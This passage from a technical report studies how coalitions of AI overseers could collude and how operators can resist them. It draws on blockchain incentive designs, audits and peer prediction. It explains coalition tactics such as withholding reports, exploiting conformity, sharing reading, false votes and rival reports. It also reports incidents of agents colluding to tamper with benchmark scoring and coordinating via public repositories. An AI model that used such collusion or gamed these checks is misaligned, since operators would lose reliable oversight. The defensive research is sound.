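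To see how conformity could help a coalition, suppose that three colluders in the committee of nine speak first and approve a harmful action. Each of the six honest members would reject it if voting alone, but hears only the colluders before voting. With a quorum of five, the action passes if at least two of the six give in. If members give in independently at the rates Ni and Zou report, this happens 8% of the time when the honest members behave like Qwen3.5-4B, 47% when they behave like Gemma and 75% when they behave like Qwen3.6-27B. In a real discussion they would also hear one another's objections, which would probably lower these figures. An operator can avoid the problem by collecting sealed votes before the discussion, and can then measure how many votes the discussion changes.

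### Small groups that never change their minds

A minority may also win over a whole population by repeating itself. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to say the same word. Once the population has settled on one word, a committed group starts saying another and never gives way. According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), earlier work found that this group must make up between 2% and 67% of the population to win over the rest, depending on the language model. In experiments with people, the figure was 25%.

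In those language-model studies, every agent could meet every other. Passaro and colleagues instead placed 10,000 simulated agents, whose behaviour came from four models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on networks where some agents have many more contacts than others. On the most unequal network, the median minority needed was 3% if it held the best-connected positions, 16% if placed at random and 35% if it held the least connected positions.

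These percentages do not carry over directly to a committee of nine. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the simulated threshold approaches its theoretical value only as the population grows. The game also differs from oversight because neither word is correct and the agents score points for agreeing, whereas an overseer should have evidence to judge. It is a better guide to committees whose honest members have little evidence of their own. It also shows that a group's influence in a discussion depends on who hears it as well as on how many votes it has.

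Influence also depends on which models take part. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, ran a similar game with 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless label. In all seven families tested, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label. When twelve agents of a larger model played against twelve of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. When three models of similar size but from different families competed, no model had a clear advantage.

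Minegishi and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger models amplifying whatever is most common in their memory. At the start, their own label is the most common, so they repeat it more consistently than weaker models repeat theirs. An operator who lets one strong overseer talk with several cheaper, weaker ones may therefore give the strong one much more influence than a single vote would.

### Experiments with hostile members

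Some experiments plant hostile members in a group and test whether the group can still reach a decision. In the number game described earlier, Berdoz and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of four, eight or sixteen. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Of 600 runs without hostile agents, only 41.6% ended with everyone agreeing on a number that one of them had originally proposed. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B.

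Mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Telling agents to be suspicious can therefore reduce liveness when every member is honest.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced the success rate, mostly by stalling the group. A lone hostile agent could not block the decision with its vote, because the eight honest agents had more than the six votes needed, so it must have caused the stalls through what it said. The study covers only one hostile strategy and two models that are now old, with 25 runs for each arrangement, so stronger models may well do better.

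Hostile members have less room to disrupt a system that only collects scores than one in which members talk to each other. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) had ten AI workers answer an exam question and several AI evaluators score each answer on five criteria. The system combined the scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. Hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. With eight honest evaluators, including Claude, Gemini and GPT models, the system chose a correct answer when there were as many as six hostile evaluators, but chose the hostile worker's answer when there were seven.

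Seven hostile evaluators out of fifteen are still a minority. They probably succeeded because their identical scores all pulled towards a single point, while the honest evaluators differed on the details and partly cancelled one another out. This would not happen with an ordinary median of each evaluator's total score. Based on the honest evaluators' totals in the paper, that method would still have ranked a correct answer above the hostile one, by 66 points to 39, with seven hostile evaluators.

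The result comes from a single exam question, and the hostile answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. A more plausible hostile answer might have needed fewer allies. The honest evaluators were not very reliable. One wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while a correct one received 55.6.

### Checking less in a team

A committee can also fail because its members leave the checking to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. No agent had a hostile role. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. No program could do both,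 so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's record when working alone, or on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

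Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. In the news task, these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

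The effect resembles free-riding, but nothing suggests that the agents were saving effort for their own benefit. They mostly kept to the parts of the program that the manager had assigned them, which is often what developers want. The effect can occur in every member at once, as in the earlier example of overseers that vote without reading.

Adding reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. An operator might likewise make one overseer responsible for each case. That overseer would have more influence than its vote alone would give it, so it would be the most useful member for a coalition to include.

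### Collusion with and without instructions

In planned collusion, members of a group coordinate on a goal that conflicts with the whole group's task. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. Each task has an explicit score, so researchers can measure *regret*, the difference between the possible reward and the reward received. A single agent's regret is how much more reward it could have received by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same.

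A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders could each have earned five more points and members only two more, the coalition has an advantage of three. Nakamura and colleagues compare this advantage with that of the same kind of group without a private channel.

They gave two agents a private channel and tested nineteen models:

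| Instructions to the pair | Models in which the pair's advantage rose | Models whose messages looked clearly more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the shared task | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The last column counts models for which an AI judge's suspicion rose by at least one point on a five-point scale. The result with instructions is convincing, because if a private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 15 or more rises would occur only about 1% of the time. Eleven or more would occur about a third of the time, so that count is weak evidence that agents collude without instructions. A private channel also lets two agents exchange more information, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy.

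Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude in writing but then acted cooperatively, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage although their messages raised little suspicion. An operator who monitors only messages or only actions will miss some collusion and raise some false alarms. The regret calculation also requires a known best outcome and a list of suspected members, and an operator of AI overseers may have neither.

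A coalition's success depended strongly on its members' roles, so its size alone would have given the wrong estimate of its power. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

AI agents have also coordinated against a check outside such experiments. Passaro and colleagues report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were taking, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that one agent cited its peers' actions to justify continuing the attack, so conformity may have reinforced the coordination. It also describes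 copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Putting overseers in separate sessions therefore doesn't prevent them from coordinating if they can all write to the same outside site.

The agents in these incidents were taking tests, not judging other systems' work. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a direct test of a narrower question, whether an overseer would cast a false vote to get a result it prefers. A model receives a ranking of the options, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast to determine whether a false one would have produced a result it ranks higher. The paper reports baselines for the test but no results for any language model.

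## Credit and tie-breaking rules that make withholding unprofitable

An operator can rarely measure a coalition's real size, so a rule that makes withholding unprofitable for every minority is safer than one that works only below a threshold. Researchers have proposed many rules to discourage withholding in mining, by changing which branch wins or who gets paid. Most of these rules raise the share a coalition needs to profit from withholding, but not to one half. An operator of AI overseers can often do better with simpler methods, because it receives every report itself.

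The test case is the ordered review described earlier, in which longer sequences of reports displace shorter ones and overseers share a fixed weekly budget. A withholding coalition collects 32.7% of the credit if it has 30% of the power and half of the honest overseers side with it in a tie.

### Changing who wins a tie

*Majority is not Enough* proposes that miners choose at random between tied branches. Under this rule, the threshold is 1/4 against the basic strategy and, as shown earlier, 23.21% against the best one. Miners can adopt the rule one at a time. If the pool would otherwise win every tie and half of the honest mining power starts choosing at random, γ falls from 1 to 3/4 and the basic strategy's threshold rises from zero to 1/6.

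However, Sapirshtein and colleagues note that random tie-breaking helps a poorly connected pool, which would otherwise lose most ties. Qubic, which averaged 28.33% of Monero's mining power, was such a pool. The rule would have raised its predicted share of the chain from 24.6% to 30.0%, moving it from below its share of mining power to above it.

*One Weird Trick to Stop Selfish Miners* (Heilman, 2014) uses unforgeable timestamps so that miners can prefer the fresher of two tied blocks, which is usually the honest one. This raises the threshold for profitable withholding to 32%, however well connected the pool is, but someone has to supply the timestamps.

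An operator of AI overseers can use the trusted clock it already has on its own server to award each tie to the report that arrived there first. A coalition that waits for a rival report before releasing its own will always lose these ties. The threshold for profitable withholding is then about one third, and the 30% coalition's share drops to 27.3%. The original scheme is weaker because each overseer follows the report it received first, and a well-connected coalition can influence which report that is.

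### Discounting late work

Tie-breaking rules do nothing against a pool that is already two blocks ahead. Publish or Perish, a rule that Ren Zhang and Bart Preneel proposed in 2017, measures a branch by more than its length. A block that arrives too long after a rival at the same position adds nothing to its branch. If it arrives in time, the next honest block can link to it, and it then counts for both branches. Either way, hiding a block until a rival appears gives no advantage in the race between the branches.

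The rule needs an exception. If a network failure separates two groups of miners, each group will regard the other's blocks as late, and the two might never agree again. Miners therefore accept a branch that is longer by some fixed number of blocks, even if it is late. A higher number gives better protection but slows recovery. Under Bitcoin's present rules, a selfish pool with 30% of the mining power is at least three blocks ahead 5.6% of the time, but one with 45% is that far ahead 45% of the time, so an exception set at three blocks mostly helps large pools. Zhang and Preneel later compared many such designs in *Lay Down the Common Metrics* by computing the best attack on each. They found that random tie-breaking made blocks easier to displace than under Bitcoin's rules, while Publish or Perish made them harder to displace only in some circumstances.

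The equivalent in the review scheme is a time limit. A report on segment 41 that arrives more than, say, ten minutes after a rival report adds nothing to the length of its sequence. The limit also penalizes honest but slow overseers.

A stronger option is for the operator to release segment 42 of the log only after it has received and published a report on segment 41. No coalition can then build a lead in secret, because overseers need the next segment to continue. Mining protocols don't have this option, since a miner can extend a hidden branch without anything from anyone else. The rule doesn't delay honest overseers, who wait for a published report on segment 41 anyway. It fails if overseers can read the log somewhere else.

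### Sharing the reward with displaced work

Other remedies let the race between blocks continue but change how miners are paid. In Bitslog's *How DECOR++ can eradicate selfish mining incentive by design* (2015), miners of competing blocks share one reward. Later blocks record the displaced blocks' headers to prove the work was done. The simplest version, reward splitting, divides the reward for each position in the chain equally among all blocks found there.

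Splitting credit turns the 30% coalition's gain into a loss. Of every 1,000 completed reports, 212 lose to a rival report on the same segment. Each side now gets half the credit for those 212 segments, or 106 units. The coalition also has 88 segments to itself, so it collects 194 of the 788 units, or 24.6%.

In general, let L be the number of contested segments divided by the number of reports written. If each contested segment has one report from each side, the coalition's share is

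(α − L/2) / (1 − L),

which exceeds α only if α is more than 1/2. No minority could profit from withholding if later reports always recorded the displaced ones.

In practice, displaced blocks must enter the record within a time limit, and a pool that stays ahead long enough can shut them out. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2025) computed the best strategy when the limit is six blocks and found a threshold of 35%. The paper's own rule divides a contested reward in proportion to each side's mining power instead of equally, which raises the threshold to 38%. That figure assumes that the protocol knows everyone's power accurately. Miners would have to estimate it from near-solutions to the puzzle, which take up space in the chain.

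Zhang and Preneel found that splitting rewards between rival blocks makes censorship easier for weak attackers, because anyone who publishes a rival block takes part of the victim's reward. Similarly, if overseers split credit, a small coalition could file rival reports to punish colleagues who report a certain kind of flaw. An operator that splits credit should therefore check whether some overseers face rival reports unusually often.

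### FruitChains, step by step

Pass and Shi (2017), in *FruitChains*, separate the work that earns money from the work that orders the record. Stouka and Zacharias (2023), in *On the (De)centralization of FruitChains*, describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Miners try to solve two puzzles at once. Each attempt produces a long random number. If the beginning of the number is low enough, the miner has found a block. If the end is low enough, the miner has found a *fruit*, which is much easier. Nobody can aim for one or the other.
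2. Fruits contain the transactions, and blocks contain the fruits. Miners publish their fruits, and every miner is supposed to put all unrecorded fruits into its next block.
3. Each fruit points to an earlier block. It counts only if it enters the chain before too many further blocks have followed that one.
4. When a pool releases a hidden branch and displaces an honest block, the fruits in that block drop out too. But they are still recent, so the next honest block can record them again.
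5. The protocol divides rewards evenly among the fruits in a long stretch of the chain. Blocks earn nothing.

The age limit in the third step prevents a pool from hoarding fruits and releasing them all at once to dominate one stretch of the chain. The limit must also be long enough for honest fruits to survive. *Securing Parallel-chain Protocols under Variable Mining Power* (2021) explains that an honest miner will eventually produce a block that stays in the chain, and that the limit has to leave time for this.

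Pass and Shi prove that honest miners with a share φ of the power find at least (1 − δ)φ of the fruits in any sufficiently long stretch, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.05, honest miners with 70% of the power get at least 66.5% of the rewards. No coalition with less than half the power can raise its income by more than 3δ, or 15% in this case. Halving δ strengthens the guarantee but doubles the length of the stretch that the proof needs.

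That length is the main practical objection. Aumayr and colleagues, whose proof closely follows Pass and Shi's, estimate the necessary waiting time at a few days. They found that with limits of six blocks, a pool with 38% of the power could take more than half of the rewards under FruitChains, about as bad as under Bitcoin's rules.

Zhang and Preneel explain why short limits fail. Blocks earn nothing in FruitChains, so a pool risks nothing by using them to displace honest blocks, and some honest fruits expire before anyone can record them again. This lack of risk also encourages attempts to reverse a payment. When merchants wait for six blocks, a pool with 10% of the power would need a prize of about 100 block rewards to make an attempt worthwhile under Bitcoin's rules and 346 under reward splitting, while any prize would be enough under FruitChains.

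The guarantee also covers only the fruits. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020) notes that the blocks may still be vulnerable to selfish mining.

For overseers, the equivalent is to credit individual findings instead of whole reports. If a coalition's sequence displaces an honest report, that report's findings go into the next accepted report and still earn credit. This would protect oversight as well as credit, because the warnings in a displaced report would still be recorded. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* (2022) objects that FruitChains relies on miners to record one another's fruits without paying them for it. An operator avoids this problem because its own software can copy the findings. But the operator can't make every finding equally hard to produce, as every fruit is in FruitChains, so overseers could choose easy ones.

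### The 2026 comparison with several pools

StrongChain also uses near-solutions to the puzzle. Miners publish them for a small reward, and each one adds to the strength of its branch. A pool that withholds one or two lucky blocks will then often fail to displace the public branch, because the honest miners' near-solutions have strengthened it.

*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios*, published in January 2026, compares StrongChain and FruitChains with Bitcoin's rules when up to seven pools withhold blocks independently. In each round, the simulator picks a miner at random, in proportion to mining power, to produce a block or a smaller item. Each withholding pool follows the basic selfish mining strategy, adapted to the protocol. The simulation leaves out transaction fees and accidental splits. The table gives the share of mining power that each pool needs to profit from withholding.

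| Withholding pools | Tie share (γ) | Bitcoin | StrongChain | FruitChains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 46% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | Not tested | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | Not tested | 38% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21% | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 11% | 13% | 13% |

StrongChain did best against one pool and FruitChains against two. Against seven pools, both were only two percentage points better than Bitcoin. Thresholds for several pools are a poor guide to a single minority coalition, since even two pools at FruitChains' threshold together hold 76% of the power. The first three rows matter most for a single coalition, and FruitChains' main advantage in those rows is that its threshold hardly depends on who wins ties.

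These results seem to contradict Zhang and Preneel, who found that FruitChains did worse than Bitcoin when γ = 0. This is probably because the simulation pays for blocks as well as fruits, which gives a pool something to lose, and because it tests only the basic strategy, whereas Zhang and Preneel searched for the best one. The thresholds of 38% and 46% may therefore be too high. Aumayr and colleagues similarly criticize StrongChain's original analysis for considering only one strategy.

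Small units of work do not guarantee protection either. *An Incentive-Compatible Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol* (2025) puts the threshold at zero for Bobtail, which combines several small proofs into each block.

An operator could imitate StrongChain by letting the sequence with the most checked work win, instead of the one with the most reports. Intermediate notes and test results would then count too. But a language model can write plausible notes with very little computation, so notes don't prove that someone did the work, as a near-solution to a mining puzzle does. The operator should count only work it can verify, such as a test it can rerun.

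### A fixed fee for each accepted report

All these rules keep the total reward fixed and are meant to divide it more fairly. Suppose the operator instead pays a fixed fee for each accepted report. The coalition writes 30 of every 100 reports. If it submits them promptly, the operator accepts all 30. If it withholds, the operator accepts about 26 of them, along with 53 of the honest overseers' 70. The coalition still has 32.7% of the accepted reports, but its income falls by 14%.

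This also holds for any coalition size and tie share, for the same reason that selfish mining loses money until Bitcoin's difficulty adjusts.

This argument assumes there is always more to review. If the only job is a log of 1,000 segments, the operator pays 1,000 fees in total, and a withholding coalition collects 327 of them instead of 300. It has to write about 380 reports to get them, and the review takes longer. Withholding is then a loss if another log is waiting, but a gain if the coalition would otherwise be idle. When the supply of work is limited, the coalition's share of the total credit matters again, much as a miner's share does in Bitcoin because of the difficulty adjustment.

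Fixed fees also reward skimming, which needs no coalition. An overseer that works ten times as fast earns ten times as much per hour if the operator accepts its reports. Paying per segment stops an overseer from splitting one report into several, but not from skimming. Paying per finding encourages it to list twenty trivial errors instead of tracing a serious one. FruitChains has a similar weakness. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* argues that miners could save most of their network traffic by producing only fruits with dummy transactions and ignoring everyone else's.

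Overseers could also share the cost of reading. Stouka and Zacharias prove that FruitChains has an equilibrium in which all miners join one pool and let its leader prepare the work, because sharing the cost of preparation saves them money. Under a fixed fee, overseers would have the same reason to let one of them read the log and to base their reports on that overseer's summary. The operator would then pay for many reports but get only one overseer's judgement.

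The obvious answer to easy findings is to pay more for serious ones, but this can make displacement profitable again. Suppose an honest overseer submits a report worth V times the ordinary fee, and a coalition puts the same finding into a rival report. If the coalition loses ties, it must write two reports before anyone else writes one, which happens with probability α². It then earns V + 1 fees instead of the 2 that it would have earned by prompt reporting. With probability α(1 − α), it writes the rival report but loses the race, and so forfeits one fee. The attempt pays when

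α²(V − 1) > α(1 − α),

that is, when V > 1/α. A coalition with 30% of the power should try to replace any report worth more than 3.3 ordinary ones, and a coalition with 10% any report worth more than ten. Higher fees for serious findings are therefore safe from this attack only if accepted reports are final.

### Choices for a designer, in order

1. Remove displacement. Assign each segment to one overseer, or make accepted reports final and correct mistakes through a separate appeal. A hidden report can then no longer cancel honest work. A slow or dishonest overseer can still delay or mishandle its own segment, and if the first acceptable report wins, every overseer has a reason to rush.
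2. Remove relative credit. Pay fixed fees, keep enough work available, and do not rank overseers against one another when deciding which to retain or train further. This leaves padding, easy findings and shared reading. It also does nothing about a coalition that wants to delay a warning for reasons other than credit.
3. If sequences must still compete, stop settling ties by which report reaches each overseer first. Use the server's record of arrival times, or a random choice if nobody can keep a trusted record. A coalition can still profit with about a third of the power in the first case and 23.21% in the second, and a smaller one can waste honest work at its own expense.
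4. Set deadlines. Start the clock when an overseer receives a segment, and give late reports no weight in the sequence, but still read them for warnings. Commit–reveal is no substitute, because it proves when an overseer finished a report without making the contents available. A short deadline penalises careful work on difficult segments, while a long one lets a coalition sit on a warning until the last minute.

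## Audits, penalties and schemes that need one honest challenger

The right credit rules can make withholding unprofitable, but they do not stop an overseer from submitting a false or careless verdict on time. To deter that, the operator has to compare at least some verdicts with the truth.

### When an audit deters

Let p be the chance that the operator checks a verdict, D the penalty if the check goes badly, and g what the overseer gains by deviating. Deviation costs pD on average, so it does not pay if

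pD > g.

Suppose careful reading uses 2 credits' worth of an overseer's computation, and the operator deducts 50 credits whenever a check shows that the overseer did not read. The operator then needs to check more than 4% of verdicts for the expected deduction to exceed what the overseer saves by not reading.

Most checks show only whether a verdict was right. A careless overseer is sometimes right and a careful one sometimes wrong. Let d be the chance that a check penalises a deviating overseer, and w the chance that it penalises an honest one. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes

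p(d − w)D > g.

If half of all proposals are harmful, an overseer that votes without reading is wrong 50% of the time, while a careful one might be wrong 10% of the time. With a 50-credit penalty for wrong verdicts, voting without reading then raises the expected penalty by 20 credits per checked verdict, so the operator must check more than 10% of verdicts to deter it. If the auditor also errs 10% of the time, independently of the overseers, the operator must check more than 12.5%. An auditor that shares the overseers' blind spots will miss the errors those blind spots cause.

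*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives the same kind of condition for students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants regrade a sample. Its scoring rule also helps when one verdict is far more common than the other. If 80% of proposals are sound, an overseer that approves everything is wrong only 20% of the time, so the operator would have to check more than 40% of verdicts. The rule therefore rewards agreement with the trusted verdict on the same case, minus agreement between verdicts on two different cases. An overseer that approves everything earns nothing on average, because it agrees equally often in both comparisons. A careful overseer agrees 90% of the time on the same case and 64% on different ones. With 50 credits at stake, checking about 16% of verdicts is enough.

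Members of a coalition can share both the gain and the penalty, so the operator should compare the penalty with the coalition's whole gain. Suppose that three colluders gain 120 credits from a bad approval, or 40 each, and the operator checks 10% of decisions and identifies every false vote. If all three must vote falsely, a penalty of 400 credits each just cancels the gain. But if they vote last and see that one false vote is enough, one member can take the risk for all three, and the penalty must exceed 1,200. A penalty that large also harms honest overseers. If 1% of checks wrongly penalise an honest overseer, it loses 1.2 credits per decision on average.

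All these figures assume that a coalition cannot predict which cases the operator will check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by suspicious behaviour, since agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### What an AI overseer has to lose

Losing credit deters an overseer only if the credit affects something, such as the overseer's training, its chance of staying in use or a goal it pursues.

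If the penalty works through training, its frequency matters as well as its average size. When the operator checks 1% of verdicts, an overseer that deviates 100 times during training has a 37% chance of never being penalised. Training may then strengthen the deviation even though pD exceeds g. Smaller, more frequent penalties would probably work more reliably. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* also suggests penalising the recent steps that led to a collusive result, not just the last one.

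The penalty cannot exceed what the overseer has to lose, so if an overseer gains more than that by colluding, even checking every verdict afterwards will not deter it. A new copy with no accumulated credit has little to lose, and so does a model the operator already plans to retire. The operator could hold back earned credit as a deposit until the audits are complete. It could also keep new overseers away from important cases until they have a track record, although a patient coalition could behave well until such a case arrives.

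For the most damaging actions, it is safer to check before the action runs. A failed check then cancels the gain, and deviation does not pay if

pD > (1 − p)g.

If the overseer has nothing to lose, D is zero and only checking every such action will do.

### Paying overseers for predicting one another

Checking reports against the truth takes a lot of work, and sometimes nobody knows the truth. *Peer prediction* instead rewards members according to how well their reports predict other members' reports. The simplest version rewards agreement, so an overseer does best by judging proposals the same way everyone else does, whether the others read them carefully or just approve short ones and reject long ones.

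Later versions compare reports across many cases and give no reward for reports that are statistically unrelated, a property that *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes. Overseers who approve everything therefore get no reward. However, proposals vary in length, so overseers who all vote by length still predict one another perfectly.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable if the scheme uses only the members' reports and has no advance information about how those reports should be distributed. Such a scheme cannot detect which feature of a case the members are reporting. If reporting a feature that is easier to check produces the same pattern of reports as careful reading, members can earn the same payment with less effort.

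Adding occasional checks to peer prediction helps, but Gao and colleagues show that plain checks can work better alone. In the committee described earlier, half of proposals are harmful, careful members are right 90% of the time and reading costs 2 credits. Under plain checks, an overseer earns 50 credits for matching the truth when the operator checks, and a flat amount otherwise. Reading is worth its cost if the operator checks more than 10% of verdicts. The combined scheme replaces the flat amount with 50 credits for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Careful members match one another 82% of the time, while lazy members, who vote by length, always match. The operator must therefore check more than 38% of verdicts before members do better when everyone is honest than when everyone is lazy, and more than 60% before a single member would gain by reading when the rest are lazy. Gao and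 colleagues prove that, for every peer-prediction scheme of the general kind that they knew of, plain checks need no more trusted verdicts than the combination.

Other comparisons of peer prediction and spot-checking have reached conflicting conclusions. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces some of the conflict to different measures of success, and proposes measuring a peer-prediction scheme's effectiveness by how much spot-checking would work equally well.

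### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score each participant by how much its answer helps a small model predict another participant's answer. In one experiment, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to deceive and retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

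These results do not resolve the problem that Gao and colleagues raised. The theorems assume that each participant has a single private answer to report, which rules out coordination on some feature that is easier to judge, and they cover only deception by one participant at a time. In experiments, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, a participant scored higher on average by staying honest than by switching to deception, however many of the others were deceiving. The deceivers were following instructions to mislead, not trying to raise one another's scores, so a coalition that aimed for higher scores might do better. The correlation between score and accuracy also varied by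 subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, pay language-model judges by a formula that makes truthful reporting each judge's best strategy whatever the others do. For each pair of judges, the formula multiplies the number of joint approvals by the number of joint rejections, then subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement. It does this separately for two halves of the cases and multiplies the results. The average payment is therefore proportional to the square of

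(both approve × both reject) − (only the first approves × only the second approves),

where each term is a share of cases.

Suppose nine judges are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors and see equal numbers of good and bad answers. The value for each pair is 0.41 × 0.41 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.16, which squares to 0.0256. Each judge has eight colleagues and so earns 8 × 0.0256 ≈ 0.205 in total.

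If four judges agree on random verdicts instead, each pair of colluders has the value 0.25, which squares to 0.0625, but their verdicts are unrelated to those of the honest judges. Each colluder earns 0.188, slightly less than from honest work. If the judges are right only 80% of the time, honest work earns much less, and three colluders are enough to profit from random verdicts.

A simpler deviation benefits a colluding group of any size. Suppose two of the nine judges share the reading, so that only one of them reads each case and both submit the same verdict. They still earn the usual amount from each honest colleague, but they earn 0.0625 from each other. Each receives 18% more than an honest judge, and one of them avoids the work of reading the case. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues covers judges who choose their reports separately, so it does not rule this out. Copies of one model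 could earn the same bonus without any plan, by making the same mistakes.

Rules that reward agreement can also increase a coordinated group's influence. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates evaluators who are rewarded according to how close their reports are to the median. When half of the reports were coordinated falsehoods, the simulation's filter kept 50 false reports and only 10 honest ones, raising the false share to 83%.

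Some new schemes need only one model. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) replaces the peers with repeated runs of the same worker, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses several answers from one model, each with a prediction of how often the others will say yes. Such methods may expose answers that change from run to run, but they are less suited to catching a mistake the model makes in every run, since it also predicts that mistake well.

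### Arrangements that withstand a coalition and a few faults

In 2006 Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a standard that covers coalitions. An arrangement is *(k, t)-robust* if no coalition of up to k self-interested members can gain by deviating, and up to t members cannot harm the others, however they behave. As Halpern notes, many games have no such arrangement, but some do if a trusted go-between helps the members coordinate.

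The first section gave a general condition, n > 3k + 3t, for replacing the go-between with messages among the members. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, show that a less demanding one can be enough:

n > 2k + 3t,

provided that the members know one another's payoffs and have a suitable joint threat. In plain words, each self-interested colluder requires two members and each arbitrary one requires three, plus one more member overall. Six members can therefore cope with one of each, and five in general cannot. Nine can cope with four self-interested colluders if nobody behaves arbitrarily, with two if one other member does, or with one if two others do. Without the threat, the stricter condition applies.

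The threat must leave every member worse off than cooperation would, even if the k + t deviators refuse to carry it out. Honest overseers might, for example, threaten to approve nothing, so that nobody earns credit. This could restrain a coalition that wants credit, but it would give one that wants to stop the work what it wants. The procedure also has no fixed maximum number of rounds in general, which is awkward for a committee with a deadline. An operator that everyone trusts can act as the go-between, so the theorem matters most where there is no such operator.

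### How one honest challenger can be enough

For some questions, a committee does not need an honest majority. When two parties dispute the result of a computation, they can narrow their disagreement to one step, which a referee can then check. This method is called *refereed computation*.

Suppose a dishonest overseer, Daria, reports that an agent deleted 52 files in eight batches. The batches contained 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 1, 8 and 6 files, so the correct total is 42. An honest overseer, Charlie, challenges her total. The referee knows the batch sizes but does not want to redo the whole sum.

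1. Daria must state her running total after batch 4. She says 22. Charlie agrees, so the error must lie in batches 5 to 8.
2. She must state her total after batch 6. She says 38, but Charlie has 28. They now disagree about batches 5 and 6.
3. She must state her total after batch 5. She says 27, and Charlie agrees. Only batch 6 remains.
4. The referee adds the one file in batch 6 to 27, gets 28 and rejects Daria's claim of 38.

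Daria cannot escape by lying about a midpoint, because the dispute then moves to the half that contains the new lie. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so three rounds are enough for eight steps and twenty for about a million. The result doesn't depend on a vote, so Daria loses even if the other seven overseers in the committee of nine all support her.

The guarantee holds only if at least one honest overseer checks the result, can pay for the dispute and gets its messages to the referee in time. Each party also has limited time for its moves and loses if it runs out.

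### Delay and exhaustion

A coalition that cannot win such a dispute may still prolong it. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could have happened on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results back to Ethereum, where disputes over them are settled. Under Arbitrum's original rules, anyone who backed a result had to put up a deposit, and each participant could be in only one dispute at a time.

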